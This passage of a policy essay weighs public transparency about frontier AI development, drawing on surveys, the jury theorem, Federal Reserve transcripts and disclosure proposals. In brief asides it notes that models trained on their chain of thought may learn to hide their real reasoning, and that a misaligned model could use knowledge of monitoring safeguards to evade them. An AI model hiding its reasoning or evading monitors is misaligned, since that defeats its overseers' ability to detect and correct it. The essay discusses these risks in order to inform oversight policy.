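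Overly long disclosures can also be harmful. The Mozilla Foundation's *AI Transparency in Practice* warns of "transparency fatigue", the exhaustion and cynicism people feel when they receive more information than they can handle. A member of the Royal Society's group estimates in *An intelligently open enterprise* (2012) that preparing data properly for scrutiny and reuse costs between 1% and 10% of research funding. A developer that publishes everything unsorted avoids this expense but leaves the work to its readers.

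Suppose a developer publishes a candid two-page summary with no evidence. Everyone can read it, and it may all be true, but readers have only the developer's word for it. In 2011, physicists in the OPERA collaboration measured neutrinos that seemed to travel faster than light. They published the results in unusual detail to get help explaining them. More than 200 papers followed, many of which examined how the team had timed the neutrinos, and the team later announced that it had found a faulty cable and a fault in a clock. A summary alone would have given other physicists much less to work with. It would still have been better than silence, because others may later show that a precise claim is false. But public transparency also requires evidence transparency, which means publishing the evidence behind a conclusion.

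Full disclosure to a closed legislative committee is not public transparency, but it may lead to better decisions than a public document that leaves out the evidence. Members of rival parties have an incentive to expose each other's mistakes, and they can object before a decision is final. Pozen places disclosure to other branches of government, but not to the public, in the middle of his continuum. He concludes that there is a lot of space between openness and secrecy, which the National Security Archive's *What is Deep Secrecy* (2010) calls "very troubling" for advocates of freedom of information. Their unease is understandable, since voters can't judge whether the committee asked the right questions. The public gains some transparency if it learns that the committee received the information, what the subject was and what the members concluded. If the public learns none of this, the society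 would score low on transparency, but its well-informed legislators may still make good decisions about AI.

A leak informs the public without making the organisation more transparent. If leaks counted, a developer could improve its score by failing to keep secrets. Pozen also considers leaks too unreliable, partial and late to replace disclosure rules. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore deserve credit only for what they confirmed or documented themselves, not for what their staff told Axios.

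### Why one document rarely serves everyone

Smith and colleagues surveyed 400 people between October 2025 and April 2026: 250 users of generative AI, 94 people who build AI products, and 56 who make or advise on AI policy. The three groups gave 13 transparency features, such as source citations and independent audits, almost the same average importance rating, between 82 and 84 out of 100. But users who gave a definite answer reported that their AI tool offered 47% of these features on average, compared with 65% for builders and 60% for policymakers. 28% of users said that current practices reflect their needs very well, compared with 53% of builders and 49% of policymakers.

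System cards show the same pattern. Among users, 29% had used them or knew of them, compared with 73% of builders and 68% of policymakers. Users who knew of them rated their usefulness at 69 out of 100, not far below the builders' rating of 80. This suggests the cards' content is a smaller problem than how few users know about them, although users who have heard of system cards are probably more technical than other users.

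The survey's percentages may not hold for the wider population, because the researchers found participants through an online platform and their own contacts. The answers also show only what participants believe is available, and 121 of the 400 couldn't say whether independent audits existed for their tool. Most of the questions were about the everyday use of AI tools rather than decisions to train or release a model. Still, the differences between the groups are large enough to make it doubtful that one document would suit them all.

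The information people need also depends on the task. In a low-stakes example, 12% of users ranked a statement of what the system should not be used for among the three most useful features, compared with 44% in an example about health. More builders wanted information about matters such as audits and training data when they were choosing between models than when they were judging an answer.

Allison-Hope and Wallace reach a similar conclusion from their experience with corporate reporting. Investors need to know how AI affects a company's finances, while governments need to know how it affects society and the economy. Civil society organisations want to know about harm to people, and AI researchers want information that helps them make systems safer. A benchmark score may help a researcher or customer but is unlikely to mean much to an investor. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings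 companies and civil society together, has therefore drafted recommendations on what companies should disclose about AI in their financial, sustainability and other public reports. The recommendations focus on "material" information, which is information whose omission could reasonably be expected to influence readers' decisions. Wallace works for Partnership on AI and Allison-Hope consults for it, so neither is a neutral judge of the recommendations, but readers can accept their point about audiences without endorsing the draft.

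A developer could serve several audiences by publishing the same claims at several levels of detail. Users might get one page and officials ten, with each claim linked to the full evidence. People who couldn't follow the evidence could at least see that it was available for others to examine. Smith and colleagues warn against using their findings to argue for less documentation. Without the technical documents, specialists would find fewer errors, and people who had never opened a system card would hear about fewer of them.

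## Does public visibility improve collective reasoning?

The case that openness about frontier AI helps a society to reason about it has four premises:

1. A few people hold the decisive evidence, and they have a stake in what others conclude from it.
2. If they publish it, able outsiders will examine it.
3. The outsiders' scrutiny will correct errors.
4. Decision-makers will respond to the corrections.

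The argument needs all four premises, so someone who thinks each is 80% likely, independently of the others, should put the chance that all four hold at about 41%. But they don't have to hold every time. A society gains if outsiders catch some errors that insiders would have missed and officials sometimes listen.

A recent version of the argument accompanies *AI 2040*, a 2026 scenario from the AI Futures Project that is meant as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040, so their governments have to decide which capabilities are too dangerous, which algorithms to allow and when some risk is worth accepting. The project compares three ways of informing those decisions.

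In the arrangement closest to today's, a small group of officials makes the decisions. Secrecy rules keep them from showing the latest information to most technical experts, so the only people they can consult about it work for the companies they are trying to regulate. These advisers may be honest, but they have a large conflict of interest.

The officials could instead share the information with a wider circle of experts, such as academics and the staff of rival companies. A rival has good reason to point out that a competitor is doing something reckless or illegal, but much less reason to support rules that would bind the whole industry, including itself. The officials also have to choose the right experts, which is hard if they can't judge the subject themselves.

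If information about AI development is public, anyone can write a risk analysis of a model, an algorithm or a practice, and others can criticise it openly. Officials still have to make good decisions, but they can draw on analyses from many groups that have seen the evidence. Courts are also better able to oversee the companies and the regulators. The AI Futures Project therefore favours total research transparency, under which nearly all frontier AI research is public.

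The wider circle probably brings much of the benefit, because officials no longer depend on a single interested party. METR's criticism of Anthropic's February risk report shows that experts can criticize a company even when they depend on it for access. The case for going further depends on how many errors such experts would miss and strangers would find. This is an empirical question, and the project offers reasoning rather than data to answer it.

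### The jury theorem

A theorem published by the Marquis de Condorcet in 1785 gives a reason to expect a majority vote to be more accurate when there are more judges. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* describes the original theorem and its modern successors. Suppose a question has two possible answers, such as whether a model has crossed a danger threshold. Suppose also that each judge has the same probability of being right, that this probability is above one half, and that the judges are right or wrong independently of one another. Then the probability that the majority is right rises with the number of judges (counting only odd numbers, to avoid ties) and approaches certainty.

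With three judges who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are. The probability is 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.216 + 0.432, or about 65%. Larger groups do much better, but only under the theorem's assumptions:

| Judges | 1 | 3 | 11 | 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, each right 60% of the time | 60% | 65% | 75% | 98% |
| All copy one source that is right 60% of the time | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
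| Independent, each right 40% of the time | 40% | 35% | 25% | 2% |

If everyone copies one source, the group is only as accurate as that source. If each judge is wrong more often than right, adding judges makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

Partial copying can also make the majority much less accurate. If 10 of the 101 judges copy the same source and the other 91 think for themselves, the majority is right about 92% of the time. If 30 copy it, the figure falls to about 61%, hardly better than a single judge, because 30 identical votes nearly always outweigh the independent judges' modest lead. Similarly, if thousands of people discuss a system card but a third of them repeat one popular commentator, they may add little to what the commentator knew.

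People can also make the same mistakes without copying each other. Secret ballots stop voters from influencing one another, but voters may still have seen the same evidence, learned the same methods or adopted the same assumptions. Dietrich and List (2004) illustrate this with a court case in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*. Suppose an outside observer knows that the defendant is guilty and hears that the first ten jurors have voted to acquit. The observer will infer that the evidence was misleading and expect the eleventh juror to acquit too. The votes are therefore not independent, even if the jurors have never spoken to each other.

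In their model, a jury can err because the evidence is misleading or because jurors don't interpret it as an ideal observer would. Adding jurors reduces errors of interpretation but can't improve the evidence. For example, if the wind has blown an innocent person's hair to the crime scene, even a thousand careful jurors may convict. As the jury grows, its accuracy approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading, which more jurors can't raise.

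Suppose that a developer's public report points to the truth 80% of the time and that each reader interprets it correctly 60% of the time. A single reader then reaches the truth 56% of the time, and a majority of 101 readers does so about 79% of the time. Even a million readers could not get above 80%. If the developer publishes more of its evidence, and the report then points to the truth 95% of the time, the same 101 readers are right about 93% of the time. Beyond a certain number of readers, what a developer publishes matters more than how many people read it. For example, Anthropic left doubts out of the public version of its August risk report, and additional readers could not have supplied them.

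According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a large group is not almost certain to be right even if its judges are independent apart from the evidence and circumstances they share, because in some situations these mislead most people into being more often wrong than right. A more realistic version of the theorem assumes only that people face helpful situations more often than misleading ones. Larger groups are then still more reliable than smaller ones, but they remain fallible however large they grow.

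The theorem also assumes that everyone is equally competent. If an expert who is right 80% of the time votes with two people who are right 55% of the time, the majority is right only 70% of the time, so the expert would have done better alone. This problem matters less when the public examines a risk report, because outsiders usually look for mistakes rather than vote, and one person who finds a mistake can show it to the rest. If each reader has a 2% chance of finding a given flaw, and the readers search independently, ten readers have an 18% chance that at least one of them finds it and a hundred have an 87% chance. Less competent readers therefore help find flaws, as long as others can tell a real flaw from a false alarm.

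### How experts behave when the public is watching

Few people dispute that developers hold most of the evidence about frontier AI. A serious objection to making this evidence public is that developers may produce different evidence if they know the public will see it. The AI Futures Project concedes that if companies could not hide the results, they might avoid research that could make them look bad, such as tests for misbehaviour by their own models.

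In *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, from her Reith Lectures for the BBC, the philosopher Onora O'Neill (2002) argues that people who expect everything they write to become public may massage the truth. Head teachers and employers, for instance, may write references so bland that they are useless. In her account, publicity mainly affects what experts write down.

Nguyen argues in *Transparency is Surveillance* that public transparency can change what experts do, because it requires them to justify their actions to people who lack their training. Such people cannot follow many of the experts' real reasons, which may be technical or rest on trained perception, as when a paediatrician sees at a glance that a baby is seriously ill. Experts therefore come under pressure to give reasons that outsiders can follow, which distorts their work. Nguyen calls this the epistemic intrusion argument.

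The distortion varies in severity. An expert may act on the real reason and invent another for the record. If outsiders can check the record, the expert may stop doing things that are hard to justify publicly. In the worst case, the expert starts to treat the public justification as the goal. Nguyen's examples include the National Endowment for the Arts, a US agency that funds the arts. Members of Congress who suspected it of favouritism pointed to the poor box-office returns of plays it had supported. The agency could have answered that the plays were daring or brilliant, but a legislator can't easily tell whether such a judgement is sincere or a favour to a friend. Ticket sales are public and easy to understand, but they are a poor measure of artistic merit.

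AI developers also rely on judgement that is hard to put into words, especially once their concrete tests stop showing progress, as Anthropic's did with Model 2. A researcher who has worked with a model for weeks may sense that something is wrong with it before any test confirms it. If the company acted only on reasons it could defend in public, it might ignore the researcher's concern.

Nguyen's argument is a good reason to let developers offer expert opinion as a reason, labelled as opinion, but a weaker reason for secrecy. He accepts intrusive oversight where the consequences are weighty and there is good reason to suspect corruption or bias, and thinks it does most harm when skilled, well-meaning people answer to careless or hostile overseers. AI developers are highly skilled, but they earn money if they conclude that a model is safe enough to sell, and a mistake could harm people who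 never agreed to the risk. Nguyen's examples are also mostly of simple measures that overseers imposed on experts, whereas a developer that publishes its full reasoning doesn't have to reduce it to a number.

*The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (Prat, 2005) presents an economic model of an expert who wants to appear able, and distinguishes information about the expert's actions from information about their results. Making actions visible can do harm, because it gives the expert an incentive to ignore useful private information and do what people expect an able expert to do. This conformity makes the decision less likely to be right and makes it harder for observers to tell good experts from bad ones.

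A simplified example shows how the incentive arises. Suppose that 60% of new models are safe to release. Half of all safety experts always judge correctly, the other half guess, and nobody knows who is which, including the experts. An expert who judges a model unsafe will be right two times out of three. But the good experts recommend release 60% of the time and the guessers only 50% of the time. Observers who see only the recommendation, and expect it to be honest, will therefore think that an expert who recommends release has a 55% chance of being good, compared with 44% for one who advises against it. An expert can therefore protect their reputation by suppressing a warning that is probably correct.

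If the observers later learn whether the model was safe, giving an honest opinion becomes the better strategy, because someone who turned out to be right has a 67% chance of being a good expert, while someone who turned out to be wrong must be a guesser. Prat also finds that information about actions and information about consequences complement each other, so it may be a mistake to assess them separately.

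For AI, the model implies that it is better to publish what happened after decisions, such as incidents and the results of later tests, than to publish only who recommended what. But the consequences are hardest to observe where the stakes are highest. If a developer takes a 5% risk of catastrophe and nothing happens, the reckless expert looks as good as the careful one. Reports of near misses can supply some of the missing information.

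### The Federal Reserve transcripts

The US Federal Reserve's Federal Open Market Committee, which sets interest rates, provides an unusually good test of these ideas. Staff taped its meetings to help them write the minutes, and members generally believed that nobody kept a full record. The existence of transcripts of past meetings became public in October 1993, under pressure from Congress, and the Fed soon agreed to publish them after a five-year delay. Researchers can therefore compare what members said before and after they began to expect publication.

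Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat made this comparison in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (2018). They used a program to sort the language in transcripts of 149 meetings by topic. The meetings took place under Alan Greenspan, who chaired the committee from 1987 to 2006. They compared newer members with more experienced ones, because newer members still have reputations to make and publicity should affect them more. A simple comparison of before and after would prove little, since many other things changed in the American economy around 1993.

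The researchers found evidence of both better preparation and more conformity. When the committee discussed the state of the economy, newer members covered more topics and referred more to data. When it discussed what to do about interest rates, they took less part in debate. To see which effect mattered more, the researchers measured how much other members later took up the topics a speaker had raised. By this measure, newer members gained influence after the change, which suggests that the benefit of better preparation outweighed the harm from conformity.

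Influence is only a proxy for quality, however, because a committee can take up a bad idea. The study does not show that the committee set better interest rates. An earlier study of the same episode, Ellen Meade and David Stasavage's *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (2008), reported that members became less willing to voice disagreement with the chairman's proposals once they knew about the transcripts.

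The setting resembles AI development in that small groups of experts make technical decisions with large effects on outsiders, and junior members have careers to think about. But committee members are public officials with a legal mandate, while AI researchers may hold shares in the company whose model they are assessing. The five-year delay also protected members from immediate reactions, whereas readers who want to influence the release of a model need information within weeks. Faster publication might well produce more conformity than the study found. Developers could reduce this conformity by promptly publishing the evidence and arguments without attributing them to individuals.

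### Whether outsiders can use what they see

Publishing information helps little if nobody reads it or if many readers misunderstand it. Nguyen describes two obstacles. The public as a whole lacks expertise in almost every subject, even though most people are expert in something. People also have little time for each of the many institutions that report to them, and they have even less as more institutions become transparent.

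Rushed readers look for a figure that seems like a sensible measure. For example, the charity-rating website Charity Navigator for much of its history gave great weight to how little charities spent on administration. Low overheads look like a sign of honesty and efficiency, but charities that compete for donors on this basis may end up with too few staff to do their work properly. The donors had correct information and drew a reasonable but mistaken conclusion from it. Readers of a system card could similarly mistake a long list of dangerous findings for a sign of a dangerous developer, when a rival with a shorter list may have run fewer tests.

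O'Neill adds that transparency can produce large amounts of unsorted information, some of it false, which confuses people more than it helps them. She also doubts that agreement among sources is worth much, because sources borrow from each other. She points out that reading more copies of the same newspaper does not make a story more credible. This is an informal version of the jury theorem's independence condition. In her view, people place trust well when they can trace a specific claim to a specific source and run some checks on it.

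The public can rely on specialists to examine the evidence, but then it has to work out which specialists to trust. Nguyen discusses a partial solution that the philosopher Philip Kitcher calls indirect calibration. Most people can't assess a theoretical physicist, but they can see that bridges stay up. They can therefore trust the engineers who build the bridges, the materials scientists whom the engineers trust, and eventually the physicists. This works because each field overlaps enough with the next for its members to recognise competence there.

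Parts of AI have a similar starting point for trust. Programmers know whether a coding model works, and network administrators know whether an attack succeeded, so both can judge some of the people who test models for these abilities. No comparable everyday test exists for the claim that a model would not sabotage its developer. People who rely on working products to decide whom to trust may end up trusting those who are good at building models but not necessarily good at foreseeing harm. Evaluators could compensate by publishing predictions that others can later check, such as how a model will perform on a new set of tests. An evaluator whose predictions are repeatedly right deserves more trust on claims that are harder to check, although a catastrophe may not resemble anything they have predicted before.

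Published evidence also attracts hostile readers. Opponents of climate and tobacco research have used scientists' openness to harass them and attack their findings. Nguyen uses these cases to show that people can use material published for other experts to reuse to discredit its authors. AI companies' critics, competitors and lobbyists could do the same. Secrecy would not stop them, because they could still exploit leaks and rumours, and honest critics would lack the evidence to correct them. But openness does expose people to harassment, which harms individual researchers more than their employers.

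In *Trust in Scientific Expertise and the Varying Demands of Value Transparency*, Metzen separates three demands that are often conflated: that experts disclose information, that the public can access it, and that additional mechanisms for criticism exist. She argues that each can backfire in its own way. The argument that transparency about AI improves collective reasoning depends on the third and most demanding of these, because even publicly visible errors persist if nobody has the time or money to look for them.

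### Trust is a different result from correction

O'Neill thinks transparency is poorly suited to restoring public trust. It removes secrecy, but she considers deception the real threat to trust, and someone who publishes a great deal can still deceive. Family and friends often trust one another without wanting to know everything about each other. She also observes that public trust seems to have declined while openness increased.

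The historical observation is weak support for O'Neill's view. Scandals, changes in the media and many other things could have reduced trust in those years, and she gives reasons to doubt that trust fell at all. She notes that people who tell pollsters they do not trust hospital consultants still want operations and complain if they have to wait. Her distinction between secrecy and deception is the stronger part of her case, and it does not depend on the trend.

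Experiments can isolate the effect of transparency from other influences. *The Effect of Transparency on Trust in Government* (Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen and colleagues, 2013) reports two similar series of three experiments, one in the Netherlands and one in South Korea. Participants saw information showing different degrees of government transparency, then rated their trust in the government. In both countries the effect on trust was small and sometimes negative, and the negative effect was much stronger in South Korea. The researchers suggest that cultural expectations about authority explain the difference, but two countries are too few to establish this.

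These results are discouraging if the aim is for people to trust AI developers, but close to neutral if the aim is for people to form accurate beliefs. This is because an experiment that measures trust, but not whether the institution deserves it, cannot show whether a change in trust is a useful correction or a misunderstanding. A more informative experiment would give one group a system card, a second group the same card and an independent critique, and a third group neither, then ask everyone questions about the model whose answers the researchers already know.

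Public criticism also improves people's beliefs only if they can recognise when it is correct. Nguyen makes a similar point about theories that expect diverse groups to reason well, remarking that a group has to be able to identify a good solution when someone proposes it. Most people who have answered a questionnaire can follow METR's objections to the staff survey in Anthropic's February report. The two organisations' disagreement about Anthropic's early warning threshold was harder to assess because it depended on expert judgement and on evidence the public could not see. Public scrutiny is therefore likely to correct specific factual claims, calculations and methods faster than it corrects overall judgements of risk, which are what decision-makers most want to know. It can still help correct these judgements indirectly, because a judgement becomes less credible when critics show that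 several of the claims supporting it are wrong.

### When decision-makers respond

Some well-known evidence that disclosure changes behaviour comes from restaurants. In 1998, Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display a hygiene grade of A, B or C. Inspectors already scored restaurants, so the main change was that customers could see the result at the door. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) found that inspection scores rose and customers became more sensitive to hygiene, with revenue increasing by 5.7% at restaurants with an A and falling by about 1% at those with a C. Hospital admissions for food-related illness fell by about 20% compared with the rest of California.

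The apparent effect of restaurant hygiene grades on health may not be real. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019), by Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader, repeated the analysis with more and better data. It found that the largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had struck the south of the state before the grades were introduced, so illness was bound to fall once the outbreak ended, whatever the restaurants did. The original method also showed the same "effect" in other counties in the region that had not changed their grading. Higher inspection scores do not prove that hygiene improved, since inspectors may mark more generously once a bad grade costs a restaurant money.

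Whichever side of this dispute is right, the restaurant grades had many advantages that an AI risk report lacks. They were simple, they came from inspectors rather than from the restaurants, and customers saw them when choosing where to eat and could go elsewhere. If the health benefits are doubtful even under these conditions, one should not assume that disclosures by AI companies will make anyone safer. A business customer can stop buying access to a model it considers unsafe, but no one outside the developer can opt out of the risks of a model that the developer uses internally.

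In *Full Disclosure* (2007), Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil compared eighteen disclosure policies to find the general conditions under which disclosure works. They found that it works through a cycle. People use the information in decisions they were already making, their changed behaviour affects the organisation that disclosed it, and the organisation notices and responds. A policy can fail at any point in the cycle. Financial disclosure works comparatively well because investors routinely compare companies' accounts before they buy shares, and managers care about the share price. The colour-coded terrorism alerts that the US government introduced after the September 2001 attacks warned people that the danger had risen but gave them almost nothing to do about it.

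By this standard, disclosure about AI works best when people can use it in work they already do. A bank's security team already reviews new software and could use a developer's account of how easily outsiders can manipulate its model. Insurers could use incident reports to help set premiums. A citizen who reads that the risk of catastrophe has risen from "very low" to "low" has little to act on, much like an American looking at a terrorism alert. The comparison of policies consists largely of case studies, so it is better at identifying plausible conditions for success than at measuring how much each contributes.

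The public usually has to influence governments through elections. In *Exposing Corrupt Politicians* (2008), Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan studied whether published evidence of corruption affected elections in Brazil. From 2003, the federal government chose municipalities by lottery, audited how they had spent federal money, and published the results. Some audits came out before the 2004 local elections and others after, so Ferraz and Finan could compare equally corrupt mayors whose voters had or had not seen the evidence. For mayors with two reported violations, publication before the election reduced the chance of re-election by about 7 percentage points, and by about 11 points where a local radio station could spread the news.

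Later trials have mostly failed to find such an effect. Thad Dunning and colleagues planned seven randomised trials in six countries that would give voters information about their politicians' performance. In *Voter Information Campaigns and Political Accountability* (2019), they reported no evidence overall that the information changed how people voted. This finding deserves considerable weight because the teams agreed in advance how to combine the results, so nobody could pick out the favourable ones. However, the trials tested typical campaigns by non-partisan groups, not official audits that become news. The Brazilian result suggests that voters respond more when an authority has checked the claims and the media repeat them shortly before the vote.

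Elections seldom give the public a chance to influence decisions about frontier AI. Few voters choose a candidate because of AI policy, and a developer may finish training a model and use it internally between two elections. In the near term, large customers, investors, courts and officials are the readers most able to act on published evidence. The White House has shown that it can limit a release, but it acted on what the companies had told it privately, so the episode does not show whether public criticism would have moved it.

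## What AI developers would disclose, and how much

Customers, investors, courts and officials can act on evidence about a developer's decision only if it reaches them in time, and what they need depends on the decision. A model's life usually involves five kinds of key decision: training it, using it internally, releasing it, changing its safeguards, and pausing or resuming any of this work. Some of the useful information exists before the developer acts, and some only afterwards:

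| Decision | What to publish before or when acting | What to publish afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The goals and principles the model should follow, the rough scale of the training, the dangerous capabilities the developer expects, and the results that would make it stop | Major new capabilities, and mistakes in training that affect safety |
| Internal deployment | The model's tasks, how long it works unsupervised, its safeguards, and the argument that this use is safe | Incidents, and changes in how staff use the model |
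| Release | Test results, safeguards, known weaknesses, and the rule under which the developer decided | Misuse, later test results, and corrections to the system card |
| Changing a safeguard or policy | The old and new versions, the reason, and the models affected | Whether the change worked as expected |
| Pausing or resuming | What has stopped, what continues, why, and the conditions for resuming | Evidence that the developer has met the conditions |

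Developers publish the most when they release a model and its system card, and much less about training and internal use. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, an August 2026 post on the economics blog Noahpinion, calls disclosure about how companies develop AI "minimal". The public would need to know, for example, how much of their AI research companies are automating, how they manage the risks and what has gone wrong.

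### Goals and capabilities during training

Dean Ball, a policy analyst, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published an early list of disclosures in TIME's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024). They had different views of SB 1047, an AI safety bill that California's governor vetoed in September 2024, but they agreed on four measures that could be either law or voluntary commitments.

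Ball and Kokotajlo wanted developers to tell the public when they first observe a major new capability, even if the model is still in development. The developer's safety plan would define what counts as major. The developer would reveal only that it had the capability, not how it achieved it, and the federal government's AI Safety Institute could make the announcement without naming the company.

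Ball and Kokotajlo also wanted developers to publish the goals and principles they train models to follow, as Anthropic does in its constitution for Claude and OpenAI does in its model spec. If a model refuses to discuss a politician, a user can check the document to see whether the developer intended this. Researchers can collect unintended cases and learn from them, and readers may notice faults in the principles. Ball and Kokotajlo argued mainly on democratic grounds that people deserved to know the principles behind systems that would become part of the economy and government.

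The other two proposed measures were safety cases and whistleblower protection. Developers would publish their safety cases, including those for internal models, with redactions where necessary. Outsiders could criticise the arguments, but the developer would not need a regulator's approval. The law would also protect employees who reported extreme risks or violations of the law. This protection makes it riskier for a developer to publish something its staff know to be false, though leaks don't make a developer transparent.

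A weakness of announcing new capabilities is that the developer decides whether a model has reached the threshold. When Anthropic and METR disagreed about the company's early warning threshold, for example, Anthropic's opinion would have determined whether the public heard anything. Regular reports avoid this problem because they are due whether or not the developer thinks something important has happened.

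Developers would also disclose mistakes in training. Many models work through problems in written text called a chain of thought, which staff can check for signs of misbehaviour. If training rewards a model for harmless-looking reasoning, the model may learn to hide its real reasoning. Ajeya Cotra of METR writes on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that many companies intend to avoid putting too much training pressure on the chain of thought, but that several have reported training on it by accident. Someone who knows about such an accident has reason to trust the monitoring less.

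### Inside the company

In AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, Kokotajlo guesses that a frontier capability typically exists for about three to nine months before the developer publicly announces it. During that time, the developer may already be using the model to build the next one.

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes a detailed list of disclosures for this period in four categories: capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. The list applies to models that do "privileged" tasks, meaning work that shapes the developer's own research or infrastructure, such as writing training code, generating training data or testing other models. It also covers models that customers can buy, which is sensible because a list restricted to unreleased models would miss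 a product that also writes most of its maker's training code.

On capabilities, developers would disclose how an internal model relates to their public ones, where it clearly outperforms them, and how it scores on a few public tests relevant to automated research. They would also give the share of internal computing used to run models for privileged tasks. A rising share suggests that research is becoming more automated, and a model's relationship to a public one helps outsiders infer what safety training it has had. But these disclosures could reveal a new training run to competitors long before release, and a sudden rise in the share might lead them to speed up their own automation. Charnock and colleagues suggest telling auditors first and the public after a short delay, and publishing rough computing figures instead of exact ones. They also warn that the strongest models may score near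 the maximum on the suggested tests, which would make the scores less informative.

The usage category covers what the models do and whether they typically work without human steering for seconds, minutes, hours or days. Developers would also report what proportion of changes to their training process a human expert reviews, and how. These facts indicate how bad an accident could be, since a model that works on training code for days can do more damage before anyone notices than one that suggests a few lines to a programmer. Rivals could learn from the disclosure how a developer organises its work, or discover a use for models they hadn't thought of, but general descriptions reduce this risk. Developers that supervise their models poorly could still be embarrassed, which is a reason for the public to want the disclosure.

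Information about safety mitigations is more sensitive. Charnock and colleagues distinguish training that shapes a model's behaviour from safeguards that catch violations. Describing the training rarely exposes a specific vulnerability, but details of a monitoring system could help a thief, or even a misaligned model, get around it. Developers would therefore publish a general account of their safeguards, how they had tested them and how their models scored on misalignment tests. They would give the details to trusted outsiders. Secrecy has a drawback here too, because outsiders find faults. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security and found several new vulnerabilities.

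Governance covers which uses the developer forbids, who has access, what behaviour it watches for, how it would respond, and how often it reviews its rules. Anthropic, for example, has disclosed that it allowed 24 hours for stress tests of Claude Mythos Preview before wide internal use. Outsiders can then ask whether 24 hours is enough. Developers may examine their own practices less closely if they have to publish what they find. They may also use a competitor's weaker rules as an excuse for not improving their own.

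Charnock and colleagues give priority to four questions that they think would tell outsiders a lot at little cost to the companies:

- What worrying behaviour does the developer monitor, and how does it plan to respond?
- How do its internal models' capabilities differ from those of its public models?
- What safety mitigations apply to the internal models?
- What proportion of changes to the training process does a human expert review, and how?

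Only the last question requires a number, so its answers should be the easiest to compare across companies and over time. A vague answer to it would also be the most noticeable.

Developers could answer in their system cards, but Charnock and colleagues prefer a separate report, because much internal use never leads to a particular product. Developers would publish it after any significant change or after 90 days, whichever came first. Even if they missed every significant change and reported only every 90 days, a capability that appeared at a random point in the cycle would go unreported for 45 days on average, much less than Kokotajlo's three to nine months.

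For now, the scheme lets developers decide which answers go to the public and which go only to regulators or evaluators. This is its main weakness as a standard for public transparency, since a developer could answer every question fully in private and publish only a few vague sentences. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026) also proposes quarterly disclosures about automated AI research, with material changes reported within four business days, but these would go confidentially to the federal government.

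Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders without access can't easily confirm a report's claims. They have not estimated how much staff time the reports would take, though they expect most of it to be needed at the start. They also note that developers could treat any list as the most they need to disclose instead of the least.

### Release, new rules and pauses

Most legislative proposals focus on model release. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) is typical and influential because it would make what leading companies already do voluntarily a legal duty. It would apply only to the largest developers, with suggested cutoffs such as $100 million in annual revenue or $1 billion in annual spending on research or capital. Each developer would publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces serious risks, including chemical, biological, radiological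 and nuclear harm and harm from misaligned models. It would also certify that it follows the framework and publish a system card when it deploys a model.

Anthropic wanted few detailed requirements because methods of testing models become outdated within months. The proposal's strictest part would make it illegal for a developer to lie about whether it complies with its framework. Existing whistleblower protections would then cover employees who reported such a lie, because they would be reporting a violation of the law. But a developer can easily and truthfully say it complies with a vague framework, so the ban works best if developers commit to something specific.

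These rules would not have revealed an unreleased model such as Model 2. Ball and Kokotajlo's proposal, though a year older, covers such models better. In June 2026 Anthropic said that transparency alone was no longer sufficient and also proposed independent evaluation and regular risk reports, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. Its draft bill of October 2026 would still require developers to be open with the public about test results, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*.

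FedScoop's *Lawmakers want FTC to take on ‘black box’ AI foundation models* describes a bipartisan House bill that would have AI developers disclose summaries of their training data and details of the computing power used. These disclosures would help a customer judge whether a model suits a particular purpose, such as assessing loan applications, but would reveal less about why the developer considered the model safe to release.

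Safeguards can change after release. Anthropic's 2025 proposal would have developers update a system card when they substantially revise the model, and a Senate bill covered in WGMD's *Senator Coons Joins Bipartisan Effort to Increase AI Transparency* has a similar rule. But a developer can loosen the filter that blocks questions about pathogens without revising the model. A public log of changes to safeguards would cover this, and could describe each change without explaining how to exploit it.

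Developers should also keep old versions of their safety frameworks public and explain any changes. OpenAI had a plausible reason to rewrite its Preparedness Framework in 2026, since some of the dangers it covers were no longer hypothetical. But a developer might raise a danger threshold shortly before one of its models would cross it. Readers need both versions, their dates and the stated reason for the change to tell these cases apart.

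A pause is easy to describe misleadingly, because a developer can stop training a model while its staff continue to use it. Anthropic announced its pause of several weeks in 2026 only afterwards, when outsiders could no longer influence its length or the conditions for resuming. Announcing it at the start would have let critics comment on those conditions, and might have encouraged rivals either to pause too or to use the time to catch up. The chance that rivals would catch up is a real drawback, but it does not justify silence once the pause is over.

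### Four degrees of openness

None of these lists would require a developer to publish its research. The AI Futures Project considers how much further disclosure could go if the United States and China agreed to control AI development. It compares four regimes, each of which must let the two governments verify the agreement without trusting each other, keep model weights safe from theft by states, and preserve consumers' access to frontier AI.

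Under total research transparency, the public can see almost anything an AI researcher can see. The computers used for research are in separate facilities from those that serve customers. Each research facility keeps model weights, some training data and a few other items in a database that no one can read, not even the company's own researchers. Code, prompts and the models' reasoning go into a second database, and anyone can request material from it. Whatever leaves the facility also goes into a free public database. The public can also buy computing time and experiment on models that are still in training.

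To protect the weights, a cap limits outgoing data to about one megabyte per second, and people bid for the capacity. Even using the entire connection, a thief would need almost twelve days to send a model with a trillion parameters stored at one byte each. The cap makes theft slow and conspicuous but not impossible, and the AI Futures Project presents it as only one layer of defence.

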